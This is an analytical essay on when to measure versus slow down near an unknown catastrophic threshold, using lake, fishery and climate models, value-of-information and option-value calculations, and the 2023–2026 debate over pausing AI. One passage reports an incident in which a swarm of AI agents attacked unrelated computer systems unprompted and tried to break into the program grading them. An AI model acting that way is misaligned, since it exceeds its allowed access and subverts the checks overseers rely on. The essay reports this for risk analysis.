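# Measuring First or Slowing Down When the Location of a Catastrophic Threshold Is Unknown

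## The choice between measuring and slowing down

A catastrophic threshold is a level of some activity beyond which a disaster begins or becomes much more likely. People benefit from doing more of the activity until they cross the threshold, when they lose something they cannot get back. If nobody knows where the threshold lies, the people in charge have to decide how much effort to put into finding it and how much restraint to use in the meantime, whether by slowing, capping or stopping the activity. Ecologists and economists have studied this choice for lakes, fisheries and the climate. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have argued over it for advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

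A shallow lake makes the problem easy to see, and Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024), in *The Economics of Tipping Points*, use it as their opening example. Farms and towns around a clear lake let it carry off their waste water. Nutrients build up slowly and nothing much happens until, at some concentration, the water turns murky and the fishing and swimming suffer. In a common model the stock of nutrients, x, changes over time as

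dx/dt = u − δx + v·x^α / (z^α + x^α)

Here u is the inflow from the land, δ is the rate at which the lake loses nutrients, z is the threshold, and v is the most the lake bed can release once the stock is high. The exponent α sets how abruptly that release switches on.

Suppose the loss rate is 1, the threshold is 2 and the switch is very abrupt. With an inflow of 1.9, the stock settles at 1.9 and the lake stays clear. With an inflow of 2.1, the stock passes 2, the lake bed adds 1 unit of its own, and the stock climbs to 3.1. Returning the inflow to 1.9 does not clear the lake, since the stock only falls to 2.9. The town has to cut the inflow below 1 before the water clears, a lag that economists call hysteresis. If the lake bed releases 3 units instead of 1, the stock stays at 3 even with no inflow, and the lake never clears. The change is then irreversible, so the town cannot undo it after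 seeing the harm.

Anyone in charge of such an activity has five broad options:

- Advance without testing: increase the activity and deal with trouble if it comes.
- Advance while testing: keep increasing it, and look for danger along the way.
- Stop and test: hold the present level until a measurement comes back, then decide.
- Advance at a capped speed: keep increasing it, but no faster than a set limit.
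- Stay put: hold the present level with no plan to move on.

Testing takes money and skilled labour, and stopping to test also causes delay. A speed cap gives people more time but doesn't locate the threshold, so its value depends on how they use that time. Staying at the current level is not always safe either. A town that freezes its inflow at 2.1 while the stock stands at 1.8 will still lose the lake, because the stock is still rising.

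### Degrees of belief and expected value

Probability here means a degree of belief, because there is no long record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. It is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a person expects something to be true, given what they know. People should revise this number when they get new evidence, using Bayes's rule. The probability before the new evidence is called the prior, and the probability after it is called the posterior.

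Suppose the town believes there is a 10% chance that one more farm would tip the lake. It can pay for a survey that raises an alarm in 80% of cases where the farm would tip the lake and 20% of cases where it would not. Out of 1,000 such lakes, the survey would raise an alarm for 80 of the 100 that would tip and 180 of the 900 that would not. An alarm therefore raises the probability of tipping from 10% to about 31% (80 in 260). No alarm lowers it to about 2.7% (20 in 740), so the town remains uncertain after either result.

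The town can decide by computing an expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. Suppose the farm is worth 10 units and the lake is worth 200. Allowing the farm without a survey then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200, or −11, against 0 for refusing it. After a survey that finds no sign of danger, the expected value of allowing the farm rises to about +4.3. The town breaks even when the probability of losing the lake is just under 5%. If the lake is worth 2,000 units, however, the break-even probability drops to about 0.5%, and the same survey result no longer justifies allowing the farm. Similarly, much of the disagreement over AI is between people who interpret a test result the same way but differ on how bad the loss would be.

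Irreversibility affects the calculation in two ways. It makes the loss larger, because the loss continues. If the town could restore the lake in one season for 20 units, allowing the farm without a survey would have an expected value of +7. Irreversibility also removes later choices. If the town refuses the farm this year, it can still allow it next year, but it would have no such choice after losing the lake. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, applies this asymmetry to AI. She argues that the stakes of regulating too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating too little, and that a halted AI industry is unlikely to stay halted for an extremely long time. She may well be right that the industry would restart, but waiting also has permanent costs. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, illustrates them in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.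 He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

### Known, fixed and moving thresholds

When people know where a threshold is, they don't need to search for it, but they can still cross it. Li and colleagues describe models in which the best plan keeps the lake clear, and others in which the best plan deliberately crosses the threshold because waste disposal is worth more than clear water. They also describe how a lake can tip even when this is against everyone's interest. Each user gets the full benefit of their own pollution but bears only part of the damage, so together they pollute too much, and the danger grows with the number of users.

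Measurement is most useful when the threshold is unknown but fixed. If the load certificate for a bridge is lost, for example, an engineer who works out the bridge's breaking weight can rely on the answer permanently, or at least for many years.

A threshold that moves is harder to deal with. If draining a wetland cuts the lake's loss rate from 1 to 0.8, the inflow that tips the lake falls from 2 to 1.6, and last year's survey overstates how much inflow the lake can take. The review by Li and colleagues includes a coral reef model in which interactions among coral, fish and algae shift the threshold. A manager who ignores these interactions may think the threshold is further away than it is.

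The threshold for AI almost certainly moves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether a model can help with a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully they trained it, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back. He rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a model that is safe behind one company's filters can cross the threshold once somebody removes the filters or runs ten thousand copies together. Testing the model alone would then locate the threshold only under the test's conditions. People could also use extra time to push the threshold further away, though how far they could push it in a year or two is in dispute.

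### Three candidates for an AI threshold

AI companies now use AI to help build the next generation of AI, a loop called recursive self-improvement. The threshold would be the point where systems improve faster than people can examine them, so that a fault passes into the next generation before anyone finds it. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of this loop, and that it could outrun human understanding and control.

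One argument for expecting a sharp threshold here assumes that each round of improvement produces r times the gain of the round before. A small change in r around 1 then makes an enormous difference, because at 0.9 the gains fade out, adding up to ten times the first one, while at 1.1 they grow without limit. The argument also assumes that r stays constant, but scarce computing power, slow experiments or human decisions could lower it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of social transformation more than AI capabilities do. On their view, even a fast loop of AI improvement inside the laboratories might affect the outside world gradually. They also say that more evidence is needed on the prospects of the loop itself.

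Another candidate for the threshold is the point at which a model lets people without expert training carry out, say, a biological attack, and enough people have access to it that somebody tries. Access can change without any advance in the technology. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, notes that AI safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. Once copies are on thousands of private machines, nobody can recall them. The risk here probably rises more smoothly, since each further user adds a little to the chance of an attack.

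The remaining candidate is the point at which people can no longer correct a system by retraining it, restricting it or switching it off. Crossing that threshold is irreversible almost by definition. Amodei's evidence is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to break into the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. The incident is good evidence that agents can behave this way, but much weaker evidence of how much more capable such a swarm would have to be before people could no longer correct it. His estimate of 6 to 12 months is a judgement rather than a measurement. People might also lose control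 gradually, over only some systems and for some of the time.

All of these cases therefore assume a sharp threshold, and the lake equation shows how much that assumption matters. With α at 5, the release from the lake bed is 3% of its maximum at half the threshold stock and 88% at one and a half times the threshold. With α at 2, the figures are 20% and 69%. If AI risk follows the gentler curve, there is no safe region below the threshold, and each increase has to bring enough benefit to justify the risk it adds. But people would also have smaller accidents to learn from along the way.

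### From the 2023 pause letter to the disputes of 2026

The best-known demand for restraint is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies. The letter, which had 31,810 signatories by the institute's count, asked every AI laboratory for a pause of six months or longer in training anything stronger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

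This was closer to pausing for tests than to staying at the current level, although the signatories wanted rules and audits more than a search for the point where danger begins. They set the limit at the strongest system of the day, although no test had found a threshold just above it, and the laboratories continued training.

Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and he compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is fair for laboratory research but weaker against the rest of the letter. Its signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking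 of large computing facilities and rules on liability, all of which governments could have begun without better models to study. The disagreement reflects a tradeoff between the risk of acting too late while waiting for evidence and the risk of giving up benefits unnecessarily by acting without it.

By late 2026 the heads of several leading companies were themselves asking for some restraint. Amodei still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants legislation that combines testing with a speed cap: risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on recursive self-improvement. According to Ya Libnan, one of the limits is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next. In a memo of the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed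 that laboratories prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, which amounts to repeatedly stopping to test. Several companies already have safety frameworks that tie test results to precautions.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a speed cap under which companies would shift computing power away from capabilities research and disclose how they use it, with an independent auditor checking the disclosures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by one year. They expect a year to be too little by itself and would use it to set up something more durable. Eli Lifland, their colleague at the AI Futures Project, goes further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an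 international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, takes the opposing side. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he argues that every laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace lets it train its models safely, since it faces significant liability for harm. He cites Meta's own delay of several months before releasing an AI agent. Under this approach, each company tests as it advances and judges for itself what is safe. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia is blunter. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's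 science and technology council, attacks the motive behind Amodei's plan. He calls it regulatory capture because it would impose fixed costs that only large laboratories can absorb. His charge is a reason to scrutinize the rules a company proposes for its rivals, but it has no bearing on whether a threshold exists.

Zuckerberg's case is strongest for harms that a court can assess afterwards and a company can pay for. It is weak for irreversible harms, where the laboratories are in roughly the same position as the polluters of the lake, since each keeps the gains from its own advance and shares the loss with everyone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a single company could try to break the deadlock. It would stop training more capable models, move its staff to safety work and products, and resume training if its pause did not lead others to follow.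 He admits that this may be no easier to obtain than a plain pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals will do.

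## What a measurement is worth before an irreversible step

The lake survey was worth paying for even though either result would leave the town uncertain. Its value came entirely from the town acting differently depending on the result. There was a 74% chance of no alarm, and the town could then gain about 4.3 units on average by allowing the farm, so the survey was worth about 3.2 units before anyone knew the result.

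### Perfect and imperfect information

In a 1961 textbook, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the general calculation for what information is worth. In 1966 Ronald Howard, another founder of decision analysis, asked how much a company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest competing bid.

Let u(a, s) be the worth of taking action a when the true state of the world is s, and let E stand for expected value. The value of perfect information is

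E[max_a u(a, s)] − max_a E[u(a, s)]

In the first term the decision-maker learns s and then picks the best action for it. In the second she has to pick a single action to cover every state. The difference is the most that any measurement could be worth to her. A real test only gives her a result y that is correlated with s, and the value of this imperfect information is

E_y[max_a E[u(a, s) | y]] − max_a E[u(a, s)]

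The decision-maker picks the best action under her posterior after each possible result, then averages the expected payoffs over the results. If the test is free and instant, its value can't be negative, because she can always ignore it.

Economists measure this value in different ways. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Schlaifer used the expected gain in money, Raiffa and Schlaifer used the expected gain in utility (a number for how much a person values an outcome), and Howard used the most a person should pay for the information. These measures can differ when people dislike risk. They agree in the example below, where the units already reflect how bad each outcome is and any fee is subtracted in the same units.

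Suppose an AI laboratory is considering one more step, such as training a much larger model. Completing the step safely is worth 1, staying put is worth 0, and crossing the threshold is worth −20. The laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that the threshold lies within the step. A catastrophe that kills most people would be far worse than −20, but small numbers make the arithmetic easier.

Taking the step without a test has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20, or −1.1, so a laboratory with no test should stay put, which has a value of 0. A perfect test would let it take the step only in the 90% of cases where the step is safe, for an expected value of 0.9. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.9.

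Now suppose the laboratory has an instant test that raises an alarm in 90% of the cases where the threshold lies within the step (its detection rate) and in 20% of the cases where it doesn't (its false alarm rate). Out of 1,000 such steps, 100 would cross the threshold, and the test would miss 10 of them. It would also raise no alarm for 720 of the 900 safe steps. A laboratory that advances only when there is no alarm gets (720 × 1 − 10 × 20) / 1,000, or 0.52. This falls short of 0.9 because the laboratory loses 0.18 by giving up safe steps after false alarms and 0.20 by crossing the threshold when the test misses it.

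### When a measurement is worth nothing

A measurement is worthless if no result would change the decision. The laboratory breaks even on the step when the chance of crossing is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If a test with a 90% detection rate raises no alarm, that chance falls from 10% to about 1.4%, so the laboratory goes ahead. If the detection rate is below 64%, the chance stays above 4.8% even when there is no alarm, so the laboratory would stay put whatever the result and gains nothing by testing.

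As with the lake, higher stakes call for a better test. If the loss from crossing is 200 instead of 20, a test must detect more than 96% of crossings to have any value. The 90% test is then worth nothing, even though it would still cut the laboratory's estimate of the danger by a factor of seven. It would be worthless even without false alarms, because the expected loss from missed crossings would exceed the gain from all the safe steps. At the original stakes, the false alarm rate could rise from 20% to nearly 78% before the test lost its value. For steps towards a catastrophe, a low miss rate is usually more valuable than a low false alarm rate. Real tests may not reach a 90% detection rate.

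A measurement can also come too late. Suppose the laboratory starts the step and gets the result after completing a fraction f of it, with the risk spread evenly over the step. At a 10% prior, the expected value of this plan is 0.52 − 1.8f, which drops below the value of staying put once f passes about 29%. If the result arrives only when the step is complete, the laboratory has already taken the whole risk and the result is useless for this decision, though it might help with the next one.

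A measurement is also wasted if nobody acts on it. A laboratory that ignores every alarm is advancing blind, with an expected value of −1.1. If it heeds a share h of its alarms, whether true or false, the expected value of advancing with the instant test is −1.1 + 1.62h, which is positive only when h is above about 68%. A laboratory that expects to dismiss one alarm in three would therefore do better to stay put than to test and advance. People who buy a test for an AI system should probably put some effort into making sure that somebody will stop when it raises an alarm.

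### A test that takes time

Most tests take time. Suppose this one takes half as long as the step, and finishing the step late is worth 0.6 instead of 1. The risk is again spread evenly over the step, the test works equally well wherever the threshold lies, and a half-finished step has no value.

If the laboratory advances while testing, there is a 5% chance that it crosses the threshold before it gets the result. There is another 5% chance that the threshold lies in the second half, where the test misses one case in ten. The expected value is 0.72 − 0.05 × 20 − 0.005 × 20, or −0.38. If the laboratory stops to test, it gets the result before taking any of the risk, and the expected value is 0.6 × 0.72 − 0.01 × 20, or about 0.23. At a 10% prior, stopping to test is the best of the four choices.

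That changes with the prior, p:

| Choice | Expected value | p = 1% | p = 3% | p = 10% | p = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance blind | 1 − 21p | 0.79 | 0.37 | −1.10 | −4.25 |
| Advance while testing | 0.8 − 11.8p | 0.68 | 0.45 | −0.38 | −2.15 |
| Stop and test | 0.48 − 2.48p | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the prior is below about 2.2%, the laboratory should advance without measuring. At a prior of 2%, an alarm halfway through the step would raise the chance of crossing in the second half to only about 4.4%. That is still below the break-even point of 4.8%, so the laboratory would continue whatever the result.

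From about 2.2% to 3.4%, the laboratory should advance while testing. An alarm would make it stop, so the test is useful, but not enough to justify waiting for the result. A laboratory that had stopped to test would respond to each result in the same way, except that one already advancing gets some alarms too late, after it has crossed a threshold in the first half of the step. At 3.4%, the expected loss from those late alarms is about 0.31, which equals the expected loss from finishing late.

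From about 3.4% to 19%, the laboratory should stop and test. Without a test, it would go ahead up to 4.8%, so only an alarm would change its decision there. Above 4.8% it would not go ahead unless a test came back clean. Stopping to test adds the most value at 4.8%, where it is worth about 0.36 more than the best choice without a test.

If the prior probability of crossing the threshold is above about 19%, the decision-maker should stay put without testing. At a prior of 20%, for example, a clean result would still leave a 3.0% chance of crossing. That risk would be acceptable for a step worth 1, but the late step is worth only 0.6, so the risk must be below 2.9% to justify it.

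On these figures, someone who puts the danger at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% would both be right to ignore the test, because the first should go ahead and the second should hold back whatever the result. The test therefore won't settle their argument. It could change the second person's decision if its detection rate were much higher, and the first person's if its false alarm rate were much lower or the stakes were much higher.

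The boundaries also depend on the assumptions. If crossing the threshold causes a loss of 200, they fall to about 0.2%, 0.35% and 2.3%, so the laboratory with a 10% prior should now stay put. If finishing late loses no value, there is no reason to advance while testing, and stopping to test is best from 1.1% up to about 29%. If a late step is worth less than about 0.18, stopping to test is never the best choice. The case for pausing to test therefore depends largely on how much value the delay loses, which people often dispute more than the quality of the test.

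### Option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open until more is known has a value of its own. Arrow and Fisher considered a wild area that a planner could develop now or later but could never restore. A planner who weighs the expected benefits of development against the costs but ignores that she may learn more about them will develop too readily.

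The laboratory makes the same mistake at a prior of 4% if it only compares advancing blind (0.16) with staying put for good (0). That comparison favours advancing, but the laboratory can get 0.38 by testing first, so it should wait.

Larry Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gives a short proof that, in any all-or-nothing choice of this kind, anyone who would hold back while expecting a poor test would also hold back while expecting a good one. An irreversible step leaves nothing to decide afterward, so better information later can't raise the expected value of taking it, but can raise the value of holding back. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. It makes waiting more attractive, but not always the best choice. At a prior of 1%, the laboratory should still advance, because it would lose more by finishing late than the test could save.

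The term "option value" covers two different quantities. The OECD defines quasi-option value, which Arrow, Fisher and Henry introduced, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) compares it with the option value used in investment theory. Quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to hold back, whereas the investment version is the net value of holding back when learning is possible. At the 4% prior, a laboratory that had held back without a test would never take the late step, so the test adds the full 0.38, which is the quasi-option value. Holding back with the test is worth only 0.22 more than advancing blind, which is the investment version. Quoting 0.38 as the benefit of waiting leaves out what the laboratory would gain by advancing blind.

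Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also distinguishes this option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. He adds that some results for a choice between full development and none need modifying when people can choose any level in between.

### When learning favours a bolder step

The laboratory example contains an exception to the irreversibility effect, in which the prospect of learning makes the laboratory bolder. Suppose the test only works while the laboratory is advancing, perhaps because it depends on watching the new model take shape. At a prior of 5%, a laboratory with no test should stay put, since advancing without one is worth −0.05. With the test it should start, because advancing while testing is worth 0.21. Epstein's short proof doesn't apply here, because the laboratory still has a decision to make halfway through the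 step.

Epstein's general condition covers decisions of any size. Let x be the amount of some activity in the first period, and let J(x, π) be the best expected payoff from then on for someone who holds the beliefs π after seeing a test result. The slope of J with respect to x is what a little more activity now adds to that later payoff. The prospect of a better test raises the best x if this slope is a convex function of π (one that curves upwards) and lowers it if the slope is concave. If the slope is neither, the effect depends on the particular test. These results follow because a better test spreads the possible posteriors more widely around the same prior, and spreading out the inputs of a convex function raises its average.

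He applies the condition to a planner who can pave farmland for highways but can never turn a highway back into a farm. Here x is the farmland kept, the slope is convex, and a planner who expects better information paves less. The details match the laboratory's case. The extra information changes how much she paves now only if it distinguishes a case where she would later want more farmland than she has left from one where she wouldn't.

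The answer is less clear when what people do now also changes how well off they are later. In Epstein's example, a saver divides her wealth between three periods and expects to learn something about the return on her savings before the second. Although spending is irreversible, the prospect of learning leads her to spend less in the first period only if her relative risk aversion is below 1. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value to her as she gets richer.

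Suppose she has 100 units, her savings earn nothing in the first period, and in the second they either double or shrink to a tenth, with equal probability. She doesn't discount the future. If her risk aversion is 0.5, expecting to learn the return in advance raises her first-period saving from about 63.6 to 65.9. If it is 2, expecting to learn the return lowers her saving from about 76.7 to 76.1, because knowing it will let her use her savings better, so she can worry less about the future and spend more now.

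Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, find the corresponding condition for pollution. In their model, a society benefits from consuming a possibly toxic good, in amounts c₁ and c₂ over two periods. In the second period it suffers damage proportional to its accumulated exposure, δc₁ + c₂, where δ is the fraction of first-period consumption that is still toxic. The damage per unit is unknown at first, but researchers learn something about it between the periods.

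Better research has two opposing effects on the best c₁. It makes society better off later, since people can match their consumption to the danger, and this wealth effect encourages consumption now. It also makes later plans more variable, because people will react to more extreme news, and a prudent society consumes less now to prepare for that. Gollier and colleagues call this the precautionary effect. If v is the utility of consumption in the second period, the precautionary effect wins when

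P ≥ 2A, where A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″

A is absolute risk aversion, and P is absolute prudence, which measures how strongly people save against uncertainty. When relative risk aversion is a constant γ, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition reduces to γ ≤ 1. Epstein found the same dividing line for the saver. The condition determines whether better information favours less or more consumption when the risk is small, when the damage can take only two values, or when utility belongs to a standard family that includes constant relative risk aversion. For other kinds of utility, some improvements in information favour less consumption and others more.

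In a simulation by Gollier and colleagues, research raises society's confidence in the true level of damage from 50% to as much as 70%. With γ at 0.5, the prospect of the best research cuts optimal consumption today from 10 to 4. If society also can't remove what it has already released, the optimum falls below 2. With γ at 2 and no such constraint, the prospect of better research raises optimal consumption today. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and say that explaining the high average return on shares would require a value of about 30. If γ is well above 1, the prospect of research is a poor general argument for polluting less in the meantime.

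Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think the exceptions are rarer than this suggests, arguing that P ≥ 2A is sufficient but not necessary for learning to favour caution. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Gollier and colleagues ask when every improvement in information should reduce consumption, and a particular improvement can do so even if the condition fails. Their own simulation includes such a case. When γ is 2 and pollution is irreversible, consumption falls over part of the range as research improves.

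Narain and colleagues also attribute the saver's behaviour to her reluctance to move consumption between periods. In Epstein's model, one number sets both this reluctance and her dislike of risk. When they separate the two in simulations, the prospect of learning lowers saving only if she is reluctant to move consumption, whatever her attitude to risk. They consider this a special case, because analysts usually just add up the benefits of an investment over time.

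The wealth effect also deserves less weight when the threshold is catastrophic. In the model of Gollier and colleagues, society can make up for consuming too much now by consuming less later. That may be true of an activity that brings the threshold closer, but no later restraint can make up for crossing it. The first exception, where a laboratory can learn only by advancing and can still stop partway, probably carries more weight for AI.

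### When restraint is also hard to undo

So far, holding back has delayed an advance without ruling it out. Environmental rules, however, often impose costs that can't be recovered. A power company that installs filters on its chimneys can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that irreversible damage is then a reason to adopt the rule early, while irrecoverable costs are a reason to wait and learn more.

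In his simplest model, society can pay once to end its emissions permanently, and the harm done by each unit of pollutant drifts at random from year to year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would adopt the policy as soon as the harm reached a certain level. Pindyck shows that society should instead wait until the harm reaches that level multiplied by β/(β − 1), where β is the positive solution of

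½σ²β(β − 1) + gβ − r = 0

Here σ is the yearly volatility of the harm, g its expected growth rate and r the discount rate. With no expected growth, a discount rate of 4% and volatility of 20%, β is 2, so the harm has to be twice as large as the ordinary analysis requires. With volatility of 40%, it has to be about 3.7 times as large. More uncertainty therefore means a longer wait before restraint, whereas Arrow, Fisher and Henry found that uncertainty favors delaying development.

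*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) studies the same conflict between emitting less to avoid lasting damage and investing less in control equipment that may prove a waste. Pindyck describes an earlier model of Kolstad's in which faster learning reduces early emissions if none of the policy's cost is irrecoverable, but can raise or lower them if some of it is. Saphores and Carr find no simple irreversibility effect when environmental uncertainty is small, but conclude that society should cut emissions immediately when that uncertainty is large enough. This is nearly the opposite of Pindyck's result, which concerns uncertainty about how much the pollution costs people. Whether greater uncertainty favors restraint therefore depends on what the uncertainty is about.

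A larger first commitment sometimes keeps more options open than a smaller one, so it also helps to check which one does. Narain and colleagues discuss a firm that has to order its machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. Ordering few machines keeps the firm more flexible if workers can easily replace them. Otherwise it is more flexible with many machines, because with few it couldn't expand if the price turned out to be high. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a condition that fits such cases: the irreversibility effect holds if information becomes more valuable as the decision-maker becomes more flexible.

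For AI, this means that whether a pause can be reversed matters as much as whether an advance can. If Katja Grace is right that a halted industry would soon restart, a pause leaves nearly all later choices open, and option value favors waiting. But a laboratory that lost its staff, or its lead over a less careful rival, might not be able to resume where it left off. It would then have to count that loss as a second irreversible step, with its own probability and severity.

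Most of these models also assume that information arrives regardless of what people do. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) drops that assumption for an unknown tipping point, where what people can infer from having survived so far depends on how fast they have been moving.

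## Finding a threshold by moving towards it

Sometimes the only way to find out whether a higher level is safe is to move to it and see whether disaster follows. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, calls this affirmative learning. People who survive an increase learn that the level they have reached is safe, but nothing new about how near the threshold is. He compares it to blowing up a balloon when we know from other balloons roughly what size is safe, but not when this one will burst. His main example is a freshwater reservoir with several users. If they draw the water down too far, salt water gets in and permanently spoils it, and the geology is too complex for anyone to tell where that point is.

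### One step or none

Suppose a town can choose any inflow from 0 to 1 into a lake that never recovers once it tips. The town thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The town gets a value of x from holding the inflow at x permanently, and 0 if the lake tips. It starts at 0 and notices at once if the lake tips.

If the town goes straight to x, the lake survives with probability 1 − x, so the step has an expected value of x(1 − x). The best step is to 0.5, which has an expected value of 0.25.

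Pausing at 0.25 to check the lake doesn't improve the council's chance of reaching 0.5 safely. The lake survives the first step with probability 0.75, and if it does, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. Going on to 0.5 is safe in two-thirds of those cases, so the overall chance is 0.75 × 2/3, or 0.5, the same as for a single step. The pause has no value because it can't change the decision. The town will go on as planned if the lake is still clear, and it has no decision left to make if the lake has tipped.

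This doesn't depend on the uniform prior. Let L(x) be the prior probability that the threshold lies above x. From a safe level s, a step of size a succeeds with probability L(s + a)/L(s). If a step of size b follows, the chance of surviving both is

[L(s + a)/L(s)] × [L(s + a + b)/L(s + a)] = L(s + a + b)/L(s)

The intermediate level cancels out, so splitting the increase leaves the risk unchanged but postpones the benefits. Diekert concludes that people should experiment either once, at the start, or never. Someone who stays put this year learns nothing, so she faces the same choice next year and should make it the same way.

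The size of the best step depends on the starting point. A town that knows an inflow of 0.2 is safe should raise it to 0.5. A town that has inherited a safe inflow of 0.7 should stay there, although it would have been foolish to go there from 0. So two towns with identical lakes, beliefs and values can be right to settle at different levels. In Diekert's model, the best step always shrinks as the safe level rises, because people have more to lose and less to gain.

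A record of safe increases also doesn't necessarily make the next one safer. Raising the inflow from 0 to 0.1 has a 10% chance of tipping the lake. The same increase has a 20% chance from 0.5 and a 50% chance from 0.8. The risk rises this fast partly because the town was sure from the outset that there was a threshold somewhere in the range. If the town had instead thought there was a 50% chance of no threshold, reaching 0.5 safely would raise that chance to 67%, but the next 0.1 would still be a little riskier than the first (6.7% against 5%). A safe record lowers the risk of the next step only if the town initially thought nearby thresholds were much more likely than distant ones.

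Liski and Salanié (2026) recount in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* that Kemp asked in 1976 how to eat a cake of unknown size. In 1994 Tsur and Zemel applied the same approach to natural catastrophes. They found an interval of levels within which a manager should stay where she is, because advancing would be too risky and she has no reason to retreat from a level known to be safe. If she starts below the interval, she should advance to its lower edge. Rob's 1991 model of firms building capacity for a market of unknown size instead produced gradual expansion, for a reason discussed below.

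Diekert added the case where several people share the resource. In his example, the threshold is again uniform on 0 to 1, and people discount the future by 20% a period. A sole owner stops advancing once she knows that 0.385 is safe. Ten users keep experimenting until they reach about 0.64, for the same reason that the users of a shared lake pollute it too much. If the known safe level is below 0.2, the ten users take everything at once, which is certain to destroy the resource. Diekert chose the high discount rate to magnify the effect. At 5% a period, his formulas give much closer stopping points of about 0.34 and 0.43.

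Those figures also apply only if the users expect one another to hold back. There is always another equilibrium in which all users take as much as they can because they expect the others to do the same. Competing AI laboratories might likewise keep advancing past the point where a single laboratory with the same beliefs would stop.

### What makes small steps worthwhile

Rob's firms expanded gradually because building far too much capacity cost them more than building slightly too much. Gradual steps also help in the lake example if the damage grows with the overshoot. Suppose that tipping the lake also costs the town an amount equal to the overshoot. A single step to x is then worth x(1 − x) − x²/2. The best single step goes only to 1/3 and is worth about 0.17. With very small steps, the town stops almost as soon as it crosses the threshold, so the extra cost nearly vanishes. The town can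 then aim for 0.5 again, and the plan is worth nearly 0.25.

Diekert finds that gradual steps are best only if the damage grows steeply enough with the overshoot. He uses this to explain the results of *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), which simulates a policymaker learning about a climate threshold from how the climate responds in each period. The policymaker learns over several periods, partly because overshooting further does more damage and partly because she can't shift the economy's capital instantly, which forces her to take small steps. In these simulations, the possibility of tipping lowers the best peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

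Small steps also make sense if people can repair the damage. *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold* (Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello, 2014) studies a pollutant whose damage people can reverse at some cost, and finds that the best series of experiments may cross the same threshold several times. A town that tips its lake at 0.5 and restores it knows that the threshold is below 0.5, and can try 0.25 next. If the town can't restore the lake, it learns the same upper limit but can no longer use it.

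The largest gain comes from a proximity signal, an observation that changes measurably as the threshold gets nearer. Suppose the water always starts to smell once the inflow is within 0.1 of the threshold. If the town raises the inflow in very small steps and stops at the first smell, it ends up 0.1 below the threshold. Its expected value is 0.405, compared with 0.25 for the single step and 0.5 for a town that knew the threshold from the start.

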